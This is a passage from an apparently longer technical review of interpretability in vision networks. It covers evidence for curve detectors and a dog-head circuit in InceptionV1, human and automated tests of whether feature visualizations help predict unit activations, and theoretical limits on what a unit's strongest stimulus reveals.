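A readable pattern of weights could still be misleading if the neurons didn't detect curves. Olah and colleagues give seven arguments that they do, and *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) supplies much of the evidence.

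1. Feature visualization produces curves, even with a diversity term.

2. Photographs that strongly activate the neurons contain curves in the expected orientation. Many of the strongest photographs for neuron 379 show clocks, so it might have been a clock detector. To check, the researchers multiplied the activations in the preceding layer by the weights and generated images from the result, which showed that curves in the photographs were responsible.

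3. Drawn curves activate the neurons too, sometimes up to 24 standard deviations above the average for photographs. Colour, brightness and whether the shape was filled made little difference. Angles produced weaker responses, which grew as the researchers rounded the corner. However, barely visible changes in orientation or curvature could change the activation by several standard deviations, so the detectors are fragile.

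4. When the researchers rotated a photograph, one neuron gradually stopped firing and the neuron for the next orientation started. This suggests that the family detects a single shape at different angles.

5. The weights contain a method for detecting curves, the one described above, and the researchers found no sign of a second cause of firing.

6. Later neurons use the curve detectors as one would expect. The next layer combines them into detectors for circles, spirals and three-dimensional curvature.

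7. A person can rebuild the detectors by hand. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Curve Circuits*, set the weights of a small network themselves, using what they had learned about the original. Its artificial curve neurons behaved much like InceptionV1's on drawn curves across a range of radii and orientations.

The rebuilt network is the most demanding of these tests, because choosing its weights takes more than a vague understanding. It shows that the proposed method can detect curves, but it can't show that InceptionV1 uses only this method. The comparison also used drawn curves, which are simpler than photographs, and the artificial neurons handled colour and texture less well than the originals.

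The fourth argument needs a qualification. Olah and colleagues write that the family covers all 360 degrees, but the measurements in *Curve Detectors* show two large gaps. Other neurons, which respond to curves in two orientations, help fill them. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) describes further curve detectors found with sparse autoencoders, including one that fits between the orientations of the known neurons. These detectors are directions spread over several neurons, so a neuron-by-neuron search would have missed them.

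It is harder to say how well the label "curve detector" fits ordinary photographs. Neuron 379 fires in only 11% of cases, and usually weakly. Cammarata labelled more than 800 image patches by hand without seeing the activations, sorting them into curves, imperfect curves, curves with an opposing orientation and unrelated images. The labels matched the activations well when the neuron fired strongly, but it fires strongly so rarely that most of the patches he labelled as curves came from cases where it fired weakly or not at all. The researchers attribute this partly to labelling errors and the rarity of clear curves.

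The researchers therefore weighted each level of activation by its size as well as its frequency. An activation of 500 that occurs once in 1,000 patches adds as much to the neuron's average output as an activation of 5 that occurs once in ten. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of the output. They consider this estimate conservative, because visualizations of the contributions showed faint curves that the labeller had missed. This is plausible, but it relies on the network's own response to judge the labeller wrong, so it is weaker evidence than the blind labels. The labels alone leave nearly half of the neuron's output unexplained.

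Curves are also an easy case, since most people would guess that a vision network detects them. High-low frequency detectors are more surprising. These neurons respond when one side of a patch has fine detail and the other side is smooth, and they seem to help the network find the edges of objects in front of a blurred background. Olah and colleagues say that these neurons confused them at first, and that the same seven kinds of argument, with small changes, support their interpretation. A tester who had never looked inside the network would have had little reason to build images with this contrast.

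### Dog heads facing left and right

Olah and colleagues also describe a circuit in InceptionV1 that detects a more complex feature, dog heads, whichever way they face. The circuit spans four layers. In three of them, one set of neurons responds to heads facing left and a mirrored set to heads facing right, and each set inhibits the other. Neurons in the last of the four layers respond to both.

Suppose the evidence for a left-facing head is 5 and the evidence for a right-facing head is 1. With mutual inhibition, the left neuron's activation is 5 − 1 = 4 and the right neuron's is 0. A later neuron that adds the two has an activation of 4, and the mirror image gives the same result. If the evidence is 5 for both, as it might be for a jumble of eyes and snouts, all three neurons have an activation of 0.

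The weights show that position matters, although the network could have responded to eyes, fur and a snout in any arrangement. For instance, the neurons that respond to a head with a neck are excited by a head only on the correct side. This is relevant to the dispute over whether ConvNets recognise objects by texture, since a detector that relied on fur alone would not need separate left and right pathways. But the circuit doesn't show how much position matters to the final label, and more direct connections to the head detectors bypass the left and right neurons.

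### Predictions that can fail

Olah and colleagues' strongest claim is that a person who understands a circuit can predict what will happen when someone edits its weights. If the prediction fails, the explanation was wrong, so an explanation has to do more than sound convincing. For example, the account of the curve detectors implies that removing a detector's negative weights from opposite orientations would make it fire on patches where it now stays silent, such as those containing both curves.

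"Zoom In" proposes studying a network as biologists study an organism, by making claims about small parts of it that experiments can refute. For a small enough circuit, the paper argues, a claim about its behaviour can even become a question of mathematics. Explanations are also judged by benchmark scores and by studies of whether users find them helpful, but either can show that a method is useful without showing that what it reveals is true.

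In 2020, the case for explaining how neurons work together rested partly on work that hadn't been done yet. *Zoom In* describes a plan to test its account of the dog-head circuit by editing the weights, but it doesn't report the result. Researchers came closest to a completed test when they rebuilt the curve detectors, because they understood the original weights well enough to write new ones.

Studying neurons precisely also limits how many can be studied. *Curve Detectors* reports that work on the curve family was expected to take a week but took months, even though the basics were understood at first glance. The family has ten neurons, and InceptionV1 has about ten thousand. Extending the method to a whole network also means dealing with polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things. If two such neurons each have five meanings, a single weight between them stands for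 25 possible connections.

Other researchers have tried to find circuits automatically. *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks* describes an algorithm that scores each of AlexNet's connections by its contribution to a category and removes those with the lowest scores. A median of 5% of the connections was enough to keep 85% of the original score on a measure of how well the smaller circuit can replace the full one. *Granular Concept Circuits* (Kwon, Lee and Choi, 2025) extracts many small circuits from ResNet-50 for a single photograph, linking neurons according to how sensitive one is to another.

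These algorithms reduce the work of finding the connections, but someone still has to work out what the connections compute. Even 5% of AlexNet's roughly 60 million weights is about 3 million. Interpreting them also depends on knowing what each unit responds to, and researchers rely heavily on generated images to learn that. If the image for an early curve detector suggested the wrong shape, a person reading the weights would misdescribe every later neuron that uses that detector.

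## Do the images help people predict what a unit will do?

If an image explains a unit, people who have seen it should predict the unit's response to new photographs better than people who haven't. For example, if the image generated for a unit shows floppy ears, someone who has seen it should be able to tell which of two new photographs will activate the unit more strongly. Researchers generated such images for about a decade before anyone ran this test on a network's internal units.

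*Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) criticises the field for relying too much on intuition and testing too few falsifiable hypotheses. By that standard, a convincing generated image is weak evidence, because it can still describe the unit wrongly. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) cites this criticism and tests a falsifiable claim, that the images help people predict what a unit will do.

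### Choosing between two photographs

The team studied InceptionV1 and generated images with the method from *Feature Visualization*. On each trial, a participant saw reference images for one channel, usually nine that activate it strongly and nine that activate it weakly. Two new ImageNet photographs appeared between the two sets, one with an extremely high activation and one with an extremely low one. The participant had to pick the one that activates the channel strongly, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The references were either generated images or photographs, and the team had included the photographs only as a simple baseline.

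Ten people took part in the first experiment and 23 in the second:

| References | Generated images | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, nine strong and nine weak | 82% ± 4 | 92% ± 2 |
| Second experiment, nine strong and nine weak | 72% ± 4 | 91% ± 3 |
| Second experiment, one strong | 65% ± 5 | 73% ± 4 |

People scored close to 50% without reference images, so generated images do help. Photographs helped more. In the first experiment, people also answered about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs than with generated images, and were more often very confident.

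To correct for guessing, suppose a person knows the answer on a share k of the trials and guesses on the rest, so that their accuracy is k + (1 − k)/2. An accuracy of 82% with generated images then means they know the answer on 64% of trials, and 92% with photographs means 84%. When the team repeated the same condition with new participants, accuracy fell by ten points with generated images but hardly changed with photographs, so 82% is probably near the top of the range for generated images.

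The second experiment compared laypeople with people who knew about feature visualization, or at least ConvNets. The two groups did about equally well, and both did better with photographs than with feature visualizations.

Critics had suspected that published images come from unusually clear units. Borowski and colleagues therefore compared randomly chosen channels with channels picked for their interpretability, mostly by Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert. People did slightly better on the hand-picked channels, but the difference was not significant. This is some evidence against the critics' suspicion, though a study of ten people could easily miss a moderate difference. It also supports Leavitt and Morcos, since channels chosen for their clear images were only slightly easier to predict.

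### Covering the dog or the ball

The two-photograph test does little to check the main claim made for generated images, that they separate what causes a unit to fire from what merely appears alongside the cause. If a channel responds to tennis balls but its strongest photographs all show dogs as well, a participant who thinks it detects dogs will still answer correctly, because the new photograph that strongly activates it probably shows a dog too. The mistake matters only when a dog appears without a ball or a ball without a dog.

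In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested whether the images help people predict a channel's activation. They took a photograph that strongly activates a channel of InceptionV1 and made two copies, each with a square of 90 × 90 pixels covered. In one copy, the square was placed where it lowered the activation most, and in the other, where it left the activation highest. Participants had to choose the copy that activates the channel more. For example, if the channel responds to a ball in the photograph, a person who knows this should choose the copy with the ball uncovered.

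The study recruited 323 crowdworkers, and each saw only one kind of reference:

| References | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Nine generated images | 67–68% |
| Nine photographs | 66–67% |
| Five photographs and four generated images | 66–67% |
| Photographs blurred except for the patch that matters most | 66–67% |

Generated images gave no significant advantage over the alternatives. The study's first two authors, both experts, answered every question and scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the crowdworkers. Simple rules that ignore the channel also came close to people's scores. Always choosing the copy with the main object uncovered gives about 63%, as does always choosing the copy where the square hides the plainest area.

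This is evidence against the causal claim, since people who could see the cause should have predicted the effect of removing it. But it rules out only a large advantage, because the margin of error was about four points either way and no kind of reference raised accuracy by more than about eight. Even the blurred photographs, which show which patch matters, didn't help more than the others, so knowing the cause may not help much on this test. A fixed square can also cover parts of both the dog and the ball, and Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that its size and shape limit how precisely it can hide the cause.

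Photographs had a large lead over generated images in the first test, but here generated images did as well as photographs, though no better. This fits the suspicion that part of the lead came from accidental correlations that photographs share with each other and generated images lack.

### Harder photographs and newer networks

In both tests, the photographs came from the extremes of a channel's range. *Don't trust your eyes* (2023), which proves limits on what anyone can predict from a unit's strongest stimulus, points out that Borowski's team chose the two photographs for their extreme activations and not at random. A network in use rarely receives such photographs. The team chose them to measure the most that the images could help, and warned that less extreme photographs might give different results.

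Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested people on less extreme photographs. They kept the same references but took the strongly activating photograph from the 99th percentile of the channel's activations instead of the very top, and made the weakly activating one correspondingly less extreme. For two versions of ResNet-50, one trained on ImageNet labels and one on pairs of images and captions, accuracy fell almost to chance with generated images and dropped sharply with photographic references. The objection that extreme photographs favour photographic references is therefore reasonable, but generated images did no better with less extreme ones. The results showed that both kinds of reference mainly help people recognise the rare photographs that activate a unit most.

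The same study tested whether newer and larger networks are easier to understand. It compared nine networks, including vision transformers, ranging from GoogLeNet (InceptionV1), with 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt-B, a modern ConvNet with 89 million. More than 1,900 people took part, and the 76,000 answers that passed the quality checks covered 767 units. People shown photographs were right about 80% of the time for every network, and no network was clearly easier to interpret than GoogLeNet. The team made generated images only for the ConvNets, because there was no generally accepted method for vision transformers, and these images were less helpful than photographs for every ConvNet. They worked much better for a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples than for an ordinary one, though still far worse than photographs. That improvement would be expected if the noise in generated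 images is related to adversarial examples.

Zimmermann and colleagues had to choose settings for the generation method separately for each ConvNet, because researchers had tuned it almost entirely on GoogLeNet. They automated the choice of two settings, the number of steps and the strength of the diversity term. Better settings might have narrowed the gap between generated images and photographs for the other networks, but photographs also helped people more on GoogLeNet, the network the method was designed for.

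### Replacing the participants with a program

Experiments like these are slow and expensive. Testing every unit of GoogLeNet would cost about $25,000. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) limited its human study to two units because even those took participants 25 minutes on average. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) proposed replacing the participants with a computation. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel developed the idea into a score that they could apply to whole networks in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (2024).

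Their program takes the two-photograph test itself. It uses DreamSim, a model trained to judge how similar two images look to people, to compare each new photograph with every reference image. Write s(q, E) for the average similarity between a photograph q and a set of references E. The photograph q⁺ activates the unit strongly and q⁻ weakly, and the references E⁺ and E⁻ do likewise. The program's probability of answering correctly is:

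p = σ(α × [(s(q⁺, E⁺) − s(q⁺, E⁻)) − (s(q⁻, E⁺) − s(q⁻, E⁻))])

Here σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and a larger α moves the probability further from 50%. If q⁺ has an average similarity of 0.6 to the strong references and 0.3 to the weak ones, while q⁻ has 0.4 and 0.5, the two differences are 0.3 and −0.1, so the bracket equals 0.4. With α = 5, the probability is σ(2), or about 88%. The unit's Machine Interpretability Score is the average probability over 20 such tests.

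Zimmermann and colleagues fitted only α to human answers, using 5% of the units from the 2023 study. Across units, the score had a correlation of 0.80 with human accuracy, close to their estimated maximum of 0.82 given the noise in the human data. To check whether the score could predict human accuracy on new units, they chose untested units of GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 with the highest and lowest scores and tested them on 236 new participants. People did best on the high-scoring units and worst on the low-scoring ones, with randomly chosen units in between.

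They then scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks, almost all from a standard software library. The average score per network ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, and GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1) scored highest. Networks with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to score lower, with a correlation of roughly −0.5. These results support the suspicion that studying InceptionV1 makes ConvNets look easier to understand than they are.

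The score is narrower than "interpretability" suggests. A unit scores well if the photographs that activate it strongly look alike and differ from those that activate it weakly. Even an untrained ResNet-50 scored above chance, apparently because many of its units responded to colour. The main results use photographs as references, so the ranking of networks isn't evidence about generated images. The program's success suggests that the human participants may also have been matching pictures by resemblance more than working out what a unit detects.

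*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) introduced other automatic measures, including how clearly a unit's examples share a theme and whether they have several themes, and compared the measures with people's judgements. Such measures make large surveys practical, but they are only as reliable as the human tests they approximate.

### Finding the answer by elimination

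*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) found a flaw in the two-photograph test. A participant can sometimes reject one photograph because it resembles the weakly activating references, without any idea what the unit responds to. To measure this, the paper replaced the strongly activating references with photographs from the middle of the unit's activation range, which reveal almost nothing about it. People should then have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer.

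The flaw seriously affects comparisons between networks. In the 2023 study, the ResNet-50 scored 83% and the transformer 80%. But the ResNet-50 gained 23 points over its own baseline and the transformer gained about 26, which reverses their order. The automatic score probably has the same problem, since it also uses resemblance to the weak references and agrees with human answers that elimination had inflated.

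Elimination doesn't explain why photographs helped more than generated images. In the second experiment by Borowski and colleagues, some participants saw only strongly activating references, so they had no weak ones to use for elimination, but photographs still helped them more.

Colin and colleagues replaced the choice between two photographs with two other tasks. In the first, participants click where they expect the feature to respond in a new photograph, and a heatmap determines their score, with 50 for chance and 100 for the best possible click. In the second, they describe the feature in words and rate their confidence. The team used both tasks to test features from sparse autoencoders, instead of single neurons, in six vision transformers, and analysed about 13,400 answers from 377 people.

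A transformer trained on ImageNet labels scored 86 on the clicking task. Four general-purpose models of similar size, including DINOv3, scored between 71 and 80, and their features were harder to describe. Unlike the automatic survey, this study found no significant relation between a model's performance and its interpretability, but six models are too few to detect a moderate one.

The confidence ratings support the warning about intuitive appeal. People were most confident about the features of DINOv2, even though that model came last on the clicking task and people's descriptions of its features agreed the least.

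### Testing newer kinds of generated image

Borowski's team tested the 2017 method, and newer ones might do better. Fel and colleagues developed MACO, which holds the mix of coarse and fine detail constant, and tested it by asking people to make a similar choice between two images. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports the results for 174 participants and three networks. The kind of visualization significantly affected how often people chose correctly, and MACO did better than the 2017 method. But the units were class outputs, which are easier to guess than internal channels because each stands for a familiar category. The study compared the 2017 method, MACO with and without its transparency map, and no visualization. It didn't test photographs, so it can't show whether MACO works better than they do.

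Görgün and colleagues asked 58 people to judge images from VITAL, their own method. Participants rated how well images matched class names and how well images of internal units matched photographs that activate those units. They also described class images in their own words. VITAL did best on all three tasks. In the description task, the median similarity between people's descriptions and the true class was more than 0.2 higher for VITAL than for the other methods.

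The descriptions are the best evidence of the three, because people gave them without knowing the answer. The ratings for internal units are weaker evidence, because VITAL builds its images to match the activations of photographs that strongly activate the unit. This gives it an advantage when people judge resemblance to such photographs. People did not predict a unit's response in any of the three tasks, or in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), where 16 students judged whether features were interpretable by answering "yes", "maybe" or "no".

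The exact percentages from 2020 and 2021 are now mostly of historical interest, because they describe a 2014 network and a 2017 method. The finding that photographs help more than generated images has broader support, since it held for every ConvNet in the 2023 comparison, including the modern ConvNeXt-B. It remains open whether it holds for vision transformers, or for images made with MACO or VITAL. The 2026 study can't settle this for transformers, because participants saw a MACO image together with nine photographs and their heatmaps. Three studies using different methods found that newer networks are no easier to interpret than older ones, so that finding looks secure.

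### Using both kinds of image

Defenders of feature visualization can reply that nobody recommends using generated images alone. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert checked theirs against photographs. The 2021 study tested this practice in its mixed condition, and people did no better with both kinds of image than with either one alone. But the mixed condition replaced four of the nine photographs with generated images instead of adding generated images to the full set, and participants took only about four to nine seconds per question. The result shows that mixing doesn't help people who look briefly, but a researcher who spends weeks on one neuron uses the images differently.

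Predicting what a unit will do is also only one part of understanding it. Borowski and colleagues accept that their test can't show whether generated images help with other work, such as comparing networks. The researchers who studied curve detectors used the images to form a hypothesis, then tested it with drawn curves, rotated photographs and the weights. Images can be useful for forming hypotheses even if they are poor guides to how a unit responds to individual photographs, as long as later tests catch the wrong guesses. The experiments described here don't measure whether generated images lead researchers to better hypotheses than photographs do. One could test this by giving one group of researchers generated images and another group photographs for the same units, then comparing how many of their hypotheses hold up under testing.

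## Does the strongest stimulus describe the response to ordinary photographs?

Generated images helped people little with photographs that activated a channel below the top of its range, and nearly all the photographs a network receives in use are of this kind. This raises two worries about activation maximization. First, it produces images unlike any photograph in the training set, and nothing in training controlled how the network responds to such images. Second, even a perfectly natural-looking image would show only where a unit's response peaks and reveal little about its response to other images.

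The edge-detecting neuron A from the first section illustrates the second worry. Its strongest patch, with a black left column and a white right column, gives an activation of 25. If its bias were −29 instead of −5, the strongest patch would be the same, but the activation would be 1. On the milder edge with rows 1, 1, 9, the original neuron's activation is 19 and the altered one's is 0. The two neurons have the same strongest patch but respond differently to most edges in a photograph.

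*Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023; revised version presented at a machine learning conference in 2024) examines both worries. It shows that someone can deliberately alter a network so that its generated images are misleading while its answers on photographs barely change. For most purposes, it matters more whether the images mislead in networks that nobody has tampered with.

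### Comparing paths through InceptionV1

If a generated image explains how a network handles photographs, the network should process both similarly. The team tested this on the class outputs of an unmodified InceptionV1, because everyone agrees on what those units should detect. A good generated image for a cat class should activate many of the same earlier-layer units as photographs of cats, such as units for paws.

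The team recorded the activations in 138 layers and sublayers and compared pairs of images using Spearman's rank correlation. This measure sorts each image's activations by size and compares the two orders. A value of 1 means the orders are the same, and 0 means they are unrelated. The team then rescaled the results for each layer so that 0 corresponds to the similarity between two photographs of different classes and 1 to the similarity between two photographs of the same class. For example, if two cat photographs have a correlation of 0.6 in some layer, a cat and an aeroplane 0.2, and a cat photograph and a generated cat 0.3, the generated image scores (0.3 − 0.2) / (0.6 − 0.2) = 0.25.

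A full comparison of ImageNet's validation photographs would have taken about 1,800 years of computing, so the team chose ten classes at random and generated ten images for each. Through roughly the first two thirds of the network, the score stayed close to 0, meaning that a generated image for a class was about as similar to photographs of that class as photographs of other classes were. The score rose in the last third. Two other similarity measures showed the same pattern.

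The team accept that a generated image may differ from photographs in simple features such as edges, but they object that the mismatch continues well into the layers where researchers describe units as detecting patterns and parts of objects.

A reviewer asked whether any unfamiliar image would produce the same result, so the team recomputed the two reference points with ImageNet-V2, a newer collection with the same categories, and with NINCO, a collection of photographs of objects outside those categories. Same-class photographs in these collections still resembled each other far more than generated images resembled photographs, except in the last few layers. So a moderate change in the kind of photograph doesn't explain the mismatch. The team acknowledge that generated images may be much further from the training photographs than NINCO is, but that would still be a problem for anyone who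 wants to use generated images to explain how the network responds to photographs.

A better reason for caution is that the comparison covers every activation in a layer, up to 802,816 of them, position by position. A generated image for "ladybug" may have red and black spots all over it, while a photograph has one insect near the middle. The two images could activate the same channels in different places and so have a low correlation. Comparing channel averages would show how much of the mismatch comes from position.

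The test also covers only class outputs and the 2017 recipe, so it doesn't show how well generated images describe hidden channels such as the curve detectors. The team suggest that the different paths might explain why photographs helped people more than generated images did. This is plausible, but those human studies used hidden channels, which this test didn't cover.

A high score wouldn't prove that an image correctly shows what a unit responds to, either. If a unit responds to grass, a realistic image of a cow on grass would score well even if the cow is there only because cows and grass appear together in the training photographs. VITAL, which matches the activations of photographs, would probably score well whether or not it had copied such a correlation.

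### Units that never fire

The 2023 version of the paper reports a more extreme mismatch. In three classifiers from the ResNet family, which includes ResNet-50, between 2.28% and 4.36% of units never fired on ImageNet. Activation maximization still produced normal-looking images for these units. Someone who saw only those images would assume that the units help the network classify photographs, but they contribute nothing to its classifications on that dataset.

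With a bias of −29, Neuron A activates only when an almost perfectly black column is beside an almost perfectly white one. A collection of softer photographs might never activate it, but gradient ascent can still find the edge that activates it most. The resulting image would correctly show what could make the neuron fire, but it would not describe how the neuron responds to photographs.

Anyone with the network can easily find silent units by running a set of photographs through it and checking which units always have zero activation. Silent units are therefore a stronger argument against relying on generated images alone than against using them at all. The 2024 version leaves out the count, so the percentages come from the earlier version.

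### Where the output goes

The 2023 version also borrows an argument from neuroscience that the later version drops. A neuron has a receptive field, the part of the input that affects it, and a projective field, the neurons that its output affects. Two neurons with the same receptive field and preferred stimulus can have different functions if their outputs affect different neurons.

Activation maximization can't detect this difference, because the gradient it follows depends only on the layers between the pixels and the unit. If someone changed every weight after the unit, the procedure would still generate the same image from the same starting noise.

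In the first section, channel A fed a stripe detector with a weight of 1, so an edge counted as evidence for a stripe. Suppose that in another network the same channel feeds only a detector for clear sky, with a weight of −1. An edge now counts as evidence against sky, and the channel's role is to stop the sky detector from firing on a photograph of a building. Both networks produce the same image for channel A, and "edge detector" is a fair label in both, but the label omits that the first network uses the channel to find stripes and the second uses it to rule out sky.

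This argument limits what a generated image can explain, but it doesn't imply that the image misrepresents what activates the unit. Researchers who study circuits already accept this, since they trace a feature's output as well as its inputs. The argument is weak for class outputs, whose purpose is known, and strongest for units in the middle of the network.

### What a maximum can guarantee

The team also analyzed mathematically how much anyone could predict from a perfect feature visualization. They treat a unit as a function that turns an image into a number between 0 and 1. They assume that the user knows which images produce the highest and lowest activations, knows both activations, and can use any rule to predict the activation for a new image. Gradient ascent only approximates these images and activations, so the assumed user has more information than the method provides in practice.

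A user who always predicts the midpoint between the minimum and maximum activation will never be wrong by more than half the range. The team proved that, if the user knows only that the function is a neural network, no rule can guarantee a smaller error, or even a correct answer to whether a new image's activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

The proof uses pairs of very simple functions. With one input x between 0 and 1, a pair of this kind is:

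f(x) = ReLU(2x − 1)

g(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − 2x)

The functions f and g are both 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1, so a user who knows only those extremes can't distinguish them. But f stays at 0 until x = 0.5 and then climbs to 1, while g climbs to 1 by x = 0.5 and stays there. Any rule that predicts the value at x = 0.5 from the extremes alone must give the same answer for both, so it will be wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them.

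Extra knowledge about the function helps surprisingly little:

| What the user knows about the function | Can they predict its value, exactly or approximately? | Can they tell whether it is closer to the maximum or the minimum? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (a black box) | No | No |
| It is a neural network | No | No |
| It is a neural network trained to minimise its average error | No | No |
| It can't change faster than a known rate (Lipschitz) | No | Only if the rate is small |
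| It consists of flat or sloping linear pieces (piecewise affine) | No | No |
| It never changes direction (monotonic) | No | No |
| It never curves downwards (convex) | No | No |
| It is a weighted sum of several inputs plus a constant (affine) | No | No |
| It is a weighted sum of one input plus a constant | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

"No" means that no rule comes with a guarantee, not that every prediction will be wrong. For convex functions, for example, the guaranteed maximum error might shrink from half the range to a quarter, but it can't be made arbitrarily small. Knowing that the function came from training doesn't help by itself, because each function in the pair is the best possible fit to some dataset.

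The entry for weighted sums is the most surprising, since a weighted sum is about the simplest thing a unit could compute. Take two units whose inputs a and b each run from 0 to 1:

| Input (a, b) | 0.9a + 0.1b | 0.1a + 0.9b |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), the minimum | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1), the maximum | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 0.9 | 0.1 |

If a stands for a dog and b for a tennis ball, one unit is nearly a dog detector and the other is nearly a ball detector, but the strongest stimulus for both is a dog with a ball. Generated images were supposed to separate these two cases. They do when a unit ignores the dog completely, but if a unit responds to the dog even slightly, its response is strongest with the whole dog in the picture.

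The proof in *Don't trust your eyes* treats a weighted sum as exactly recoverable when its minimum is at (0, 0). The two sums above are a counterexample, so the limit applies slightly more widely than the paper claims. The paper's own example uses other corners. The functions a and 1 − b are both 0 at (0, 1) and 1 at (1, 0), but at (1, 1) a is 1 and 1 − b is 0.

### How much the theorems rule out

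These theorems are about guarantees that cover a whole class of functions, as is the attribution theorem by Bilodeau, who also co-wrote this paper. They don't show that the units of a trained network are hard to predict. People in the human studies did better than chance, which is consistent with the theorems because their way of reading the images may suit the units that training on photographs tends to produce. The team reply that a person can't know in advance whether a particular unit is one of these, and that their counterexamples are simple functions a network could easily learn. How often training produces such functions is an open question, and the team say that answering it would probably require solving large problems in learning theory.

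The theorems also assume that the user has only the extremes, but a researcher with a copy of the network can measure the unit's activation on any image. In the dog and ball example, one measurement at (1, 0) is enough to tell which unit is which. Photographs have too many pixels for a few measurements to determine a unit's response to every image, but a random sample of photographs gives a fair estimate of how the unit responds to photographs of that kind.

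Adding photographs that activate a unit at several levels is much more informative than adding only those that activate it most. The team note that their results extend to the strongest dataset examples, because these also describe only the top of the unit's range. For the curve detector whose image patches Cammarata labelled by hand, the strongest examples alone would not have shown how loosely the label fits the weaker responses.

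In their 2024 conference poster, Geirhos and colleagues recommend feature visualization for exploring a network and forming hypotheses, but not for confirming them. They add in the paper that researchers should always combine it with other methods, including photographs. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert did something close to this in 2017, so the two sides disagree less about good practice than the paper's title suggests. They still disagree about how much a picture shows on its own.

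How much we can learn from the maximum also depends on the constraints on the image. The two weighted sums share a maximum only because each input can reach its limit independently. If the input has a fixed length of 1, as in the earlier example of activation maximization, the best input points in the direction of the weights. It is about (0.99, 0.11) for 0.9a + 0.1b and (0.11, 0.99) for 0.1a + 0.9b, so the two pictures would be clearly different. The team concede something similar about weighted sums with unlimited inputs or a penalty on the image. Units in deep layers aren't weighted sums of pixels, so this helps only to the extent that a unit is roughly linear.

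If simple functions are easier to understand from their maximum, people should find the more linear units easier to interpret. The team tested this on 84 units of InceptionV1 that people had already tried to interpret in the 2023 study. For each unit, they started gradient ascent from 20 photographs that activate it strongly and measured the angle between the gradients at successive steps. The angle would be zero for a perfectly linear unit, because the gradient of a weighted sum never changes.

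Units with smaller angles were somewhat easier for people to interpret, with a rank correlation of −0.36. That figure covers only the first few steps, and the correlation weakens when all 512 are included. How far the whole path strays from a straight line had almost no correlation with human accuracy (0.02). Even the stronger correlation accounts for only about 13% of the variation in the units' ranks. The team suggest trying to design networks with more linear units, but they call the evidence preliminary, and it is too weak to justify doing so.

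### Strong activation and clear images

If the image that activates a unit most strongly is an extreme case, one that activates it somewhat less might explain the unit better. Two studies from 2026 support this idea, though neither is about a ConvNet classifier.

Bladon and Bent (2026) applied activation maximization to TRIBE v2, a model of the human brain, in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*. The model takes activations from a network trained on video and predicts brain scans of people watching the same material. It is a useful test case because neuroscientists already know what several brain regions respond to. They generated images for seven regions, maximizing each region's predicted response minus the average response of the rest of the cortex.

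For the fusiform face area, a region that responds to faces, all five runs produced images with eyes, noses or mouths, so the strongest stimulus indicated the right category. But the best image had a predicted activation of 0.339, about four times the 0.080 for a photograph of a face. This comparison uses only one photograph and predicted rather than measured activity, but it shows that a generated image can have a much higher predicted activation than an ordinary example of what it depicts.

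The colour version reached 0.343, slightly more than the grey one, but part of its score came from fine adversarial texture over the face. Bladon and Bent used grey images for their main results because they consider the grey score a more faithful measure of the response to a face. A researcher who kept the image with the highest activation would have chosen the noisier one.

The highest activation of any region, 0.490, came from the middle temporal area, which responds to motion. The procedure could generate only still images, and it produced streaks that look like a long-exposure photograph of a moving scene. Neuroscientists recognise these as hints of motion, but someone who didn't know the region's function could easily conclude that it detects diagonal streaks. At best, the search finds the strongest stimulus among those it allows, and a high activation doesn't show that these include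 the right kind.

A strong response isn't specific to one region either. The image for visual area V3 had a predicted activation of 0.179 in V3 and 0.251 in the neighbouring area V4, even though the procedure penalised responses outside V3.

Zhou and colleagues measured the trade-off between activation and naturalness in a small artificial example, with points in a plane standing for images. They measured how far their distribution lay from the natural one at each required average activation, on a scale from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions with no overlap:

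| Required average activation | Distance from the natural distribution |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 |
| 6 | 0.31 |
| 7 | 0.51 |

Even the best compromise moves further from natural examples as the required activation rises. Real images have far more dimensions, so these numbers don't carry over to a real network, but the trade-off should still go in the same direction.

The gap between generated images and photographs also depends on the network. *Don't trust your eyes* reports that the two produce more similar activations in a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples than in an ordinary ResNet-50, and that some units in the trained network respond slightly more to certain photographs than to their own generated images. The smaller distance between a unit's peak and its ordinary activations may partly explain why generated images helped people more with a network trained this way.

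## What explanations of neuron interaction can and cannot establish

Even if every generated image described its unit correctly, an account of how the units work together could still be wrong. It also depends on the assumptions that neurons are the right parts to describe, that each part has a definite share of the credit for an output, and that whatever the account leaves out doesn't matter. Each assumption fails in some cases, and researchers have found only partial remedies.

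### Neurons with several meanings

Neuron 55 in InceptionV1's layer mixed4e is polysemantic. It fires on cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues reject the explanation that it responds to some subtle property all three share, because the images generated for the neuron show a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs, and shiny car fronts as separate things. The images in *Feature Visualization*, generated with a diversity term, show cats, foxes and car bodies.

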